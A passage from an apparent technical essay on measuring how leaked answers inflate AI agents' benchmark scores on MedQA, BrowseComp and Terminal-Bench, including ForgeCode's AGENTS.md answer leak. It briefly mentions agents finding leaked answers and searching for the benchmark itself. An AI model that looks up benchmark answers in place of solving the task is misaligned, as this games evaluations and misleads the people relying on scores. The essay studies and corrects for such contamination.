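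The search-off baseline is probably too low, because using it means counting everything the agent gained from searching as a leak. On the 1,582 questions with no detected answer page, the agent scored 84.7 percent with search, about 12 points above its search-off score on the whole set. If those questions were of average difficulty, most of that gain came from ordinary research, which would have helped on the exposed questions too.

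The 84.4 percent baseline avoids this problem but assumes, as the paper states, that the exposed questions are as hard as the others. That may not hold for the 183 questions whose wording also appeared on a page without the answer, since the agent did badly on the 115 questions where it found only the wording. Comparing the 183 with those 115, and the other 324 with the questions that had only a suspicious link, gives an inflation of about 4.5 points. This figure is rough because one comparison group has only 115 questions. The agent's accuracy on the same 507 questions with search turned off would be a better baseline.

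Comparing answers to the same question before and after the agent found a leaked answer would remove differences in difficulty, and the paper records the agent's tentative answers just before and just after. On MedMCQA, the agent was right 19.3 percent of the time before and 79.5 percent after. But a turn with no tentative answer counts as wrong, so the 19.3 percent mostly reflects questions the agent had not yet answered. Using it as the baseline would put the inflation at 18 points, more than the 15 points that search added to the whole score.

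### When exposed questions are harder

Simply comparing accuracy on questions with and without a leak can even make the leak look harmful. On MedQA, the agent correctly answered 88.0 percent of the questions where it came across a suspicious link and 92.8 percent of the others. The likely reason is that it searched longer on hard questions and so found more suspicious links, not that the links lowered its accuracy.

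Counting only pages that contained the answer gives a more sensible result. The agent opened such a page for 34 of the 1,273 MedQA questions and got 33 of them right. The inflation is about 0.2 points, whether $a_{\text{clean}}$ is the 88.0 percent above or the 89.0 percent accuracy with search turned off.

The same confusion can make a leak look larger than it was. The paper reports inflation of up to 4 percent, with the highest figure on the biology and chemistry questions from HLE. That figure matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8 percent) and on those without a suspicious link (20.8 percent). But the agent opened a page containing the answer for only three questions. Even if it would have failed all three without those pages, they added at most about 2 points. The rest of the gap comes mainly from questions with a suspicious link but no detected answer.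 Those questions may have been easier, or the detector may have missed some leaks.

### Repeating the BrowseComp questions

A clean re-run uses the same questions, so differences in difficulty cannot distort the comparison. In Claude Opus 4.6's multi-agent BrowseComp run, Anthropic flagged 11 answers. It blocked the leaking pages and re-ran those problems, and 8 of the answers were still correct. Anthropic also flagged 11 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a generally less capable model, and 5 of them stayed correct. For the single-agent runs, it counted the flagged answers as wrong without re-running the problems.

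| Run | Newly flagged answers | Correct on re-run | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 8 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 5 | 82.62% | 82.07% |
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | Not re-run | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | Not re-run | 74.72% | 74.01% |

In the multi-agent runs, correcting for the same number of leaks lowered Sonnet's score about twice as much as Opus's. That fits the formula, since a weaker solver has a lower $a_{\text{clean}}$ and gains more from an answer. But the two models' flagged problems may differ, and 8 and 5 out of 11 are close enough that chance could explain the difference. Sonnet's published drop equals seven of the 1,266 questions, but it lost only six answers in the re-run, and the system card does not explain the seventh.

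Counting every flagged answer as wrong sets $a_{\text{clean}}$ to zero, which gives the largest inflation those answers could have caused. For the multi-agent Opus run, this would have lowered the score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. Such a penalty is reasonable when a re-run is too expensive, but it usually overstates the inflation.

A re-run can also overstate the leak's effect on the score if it covers only problems that were answered correctly the first time. Suppose Opus would pass each of the 11 problems 80 percent of the time without a leak. About two would then fail in a typical re-run, so most of the three lost answers could be bad luck. Re-running a similar number of problems whose correct answers weren't flagged would show how many fail by chance.

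Failed runs also need to be repeated with the leak blocked, because some might then pass, such as those in which Opus searched for the benchmark instead of the answer. Repeating only the runs with correct answers would miss these.

### ForgeCode at 79.8 and 71.7 percent

Two corrections of ForgeCode's Terminal-Bench score show how much the corrected score depends on which runs an evaluator considers affected. ForgeCode, whose AGENTS.md file contained test answers, originally scored 81.8 percent with Claude Opus 4.6. At that score, its 364 successful traces imply 445 runs, five for each of the 89 tasks.

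The narrower correction, reported in Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, changed the scores of some trials to zero. The update does not give the number of trials or the new total, but Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a copy of the official leaderboard, lists ForgeCode with the same model at 79.8 percent. Changing nine of the 364 passes to failures leaves 355 passes in 445 trials, which is also 79.8 percent. The team therefore probably rescored nine trials, the number of cases that Stein and colleagues had confirmed.

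Stein and colleagues used substitution and got about 71.7 percent, a loss of 10 points, or about 45 runs. Each substitution can remove at most one pass, so they must have replaced at least 45 passes, far more than the nine confirmed leaks. They probably replaced many of the 110 successful traces that mentioned AGENTS.md or project guidelines. Many of those files seem to have held ordinary advice, so some of the 10 points may have come from legitimate instructions.

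The corrected score also depends on which configuration supplies the replacement runs. On Codesota's list, other agents using Claude Opus 4.6 range from Crux at 66.9 percent to Capy at 75.3 percent. If an evaluator replaced 110 of ForgeCode's 445 runs, and Crux and Capy differed by the same 8.4 points on those tasks, the choice between them would change ForgeCode's corrected score by about 2 points. Either agent's runs may also contain leaks.

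Replacing only successful runs creates the same bias as repeating only correct answers. Suppose ForgeCode and its substitute both pass the affected tasks 85 percent of the time, and neither has a leak. Replacing 110 ForgeCode passes with the substitute's results would still turn about 16 of them into failures, lowering the score by 3.7 points. An evaluator can avoid this bias by replacing every run of an affected task, including the failures.

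The 79.8 percent figure is a good correction for the confirmed cases. ForgeCode would probably have got those four runs wrong without the leak, because its own search on the embedding-model question had failed. The 71.7 percent figure allows for unconfirmed leaks but also removes some legitimate passes, so it is best treated as a pessimistic estimate of ForgeCode's ability with this model.

### Lost tools, changed tasks and missed leaks

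Closing a channel can remove something the solver legitimately needs. Turning off search does this to a research agent, and removing the file tools did it in Wahi's comparison. Anthropic's re-runs were better in this respect because they blocked only the leaking pages, so the model could still search the web.

Random variation is a greater problem when an evaluator repeats the whole benchmark. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page lists 95 percent confidence intervals of about 2 to 3 points either way for the ten leading entries. A full clean re-run of ForgeCode could therefore fail to detect a leak that raised its score by 2 points. Rescoring nine trials doesn't add this variation because the other 436 results stay the same. On BrowseComp, the standard error of a score near 87 percent can be as large as 1 point. That is four times the drop Anthropic measured for Opus by repeating only the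 flagged problems.

The test may also change between the original run and the repeat. Terminal-Bench (2026) found nine tasks whose external dependencies, such as software downloaded during a run, had changed after the benchmark's release. Other tasks were too sensitive to hardware and network settings. After the team fixed these and other faults, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.1 points higher. This increase had nothing to do with a leak, but it is larger than either correction to ForgeCode's score. An evaluator should therefore run the open and closed versions at about the same time, on the same machines.

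Undetected leaks distort a comparison by exposure because they make $e$ too small and raise the accuracy of the supposedly clean group. If the answer detector had the same 83.3 percent recall on MedMCQA as on Medbullets, it missed about 100 exposed questions. If accuracy on those questions was the same as on the detected leaks, moving them out of the clean group raises the estimate from 2.5 points to about 3. A clean re-run also misses leaks through any channel that stays open.

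### Inflation that differs between configurations

A gate doesn't need to know either configuration's inflation exactly. It needs the difference, because

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{real gain} + (\text{inflation}_{\text{edited}} - \text{inflation}_{\text{current}}).$$

A developer can find this difference by running each configuration with the suspected channel open and then closed. Suppose the airline agent gets these results on the 100 hidden items:

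| Configuration | Channel open | Channel closed |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 74 | 70 |
| Edited | 82 | 71 |

Only 1 point of the edit's 8-point gain is real, because the leak adds 4 points to the current configuration's score and 11 to the edited one's. The gate could use the right-hand column alone, and a gain of 1 point on 100 items is too small to trust. The left-hand column is still useful for measuring how much earlier scores overstated the agent's ability.

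Two configurations being compared need the same correction. Anthropic reran the flagged problems for its multi-agent Opus run but counted those from the single-agent run as wrong. With these corrections, the multi-agent system leads by 2.8 points. Counting the flagged answers as wrong in both runs would have made the lead 2.2 points. The multi-agent system leads either way, but a 0.6-point difference could change the decision on an edit with a smaller effect.

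A large error in scores can leave their order almost unchanged. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, yet the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. This is only indirect evidence about leaks, because a faulty task affects every agent that attempts it, while ForgeCode's file helped only ForgeCode. Also, agents with similar scores can change places even when the correlation across 19 agents of very different strength is high, and a gate nearly always compares such agents.
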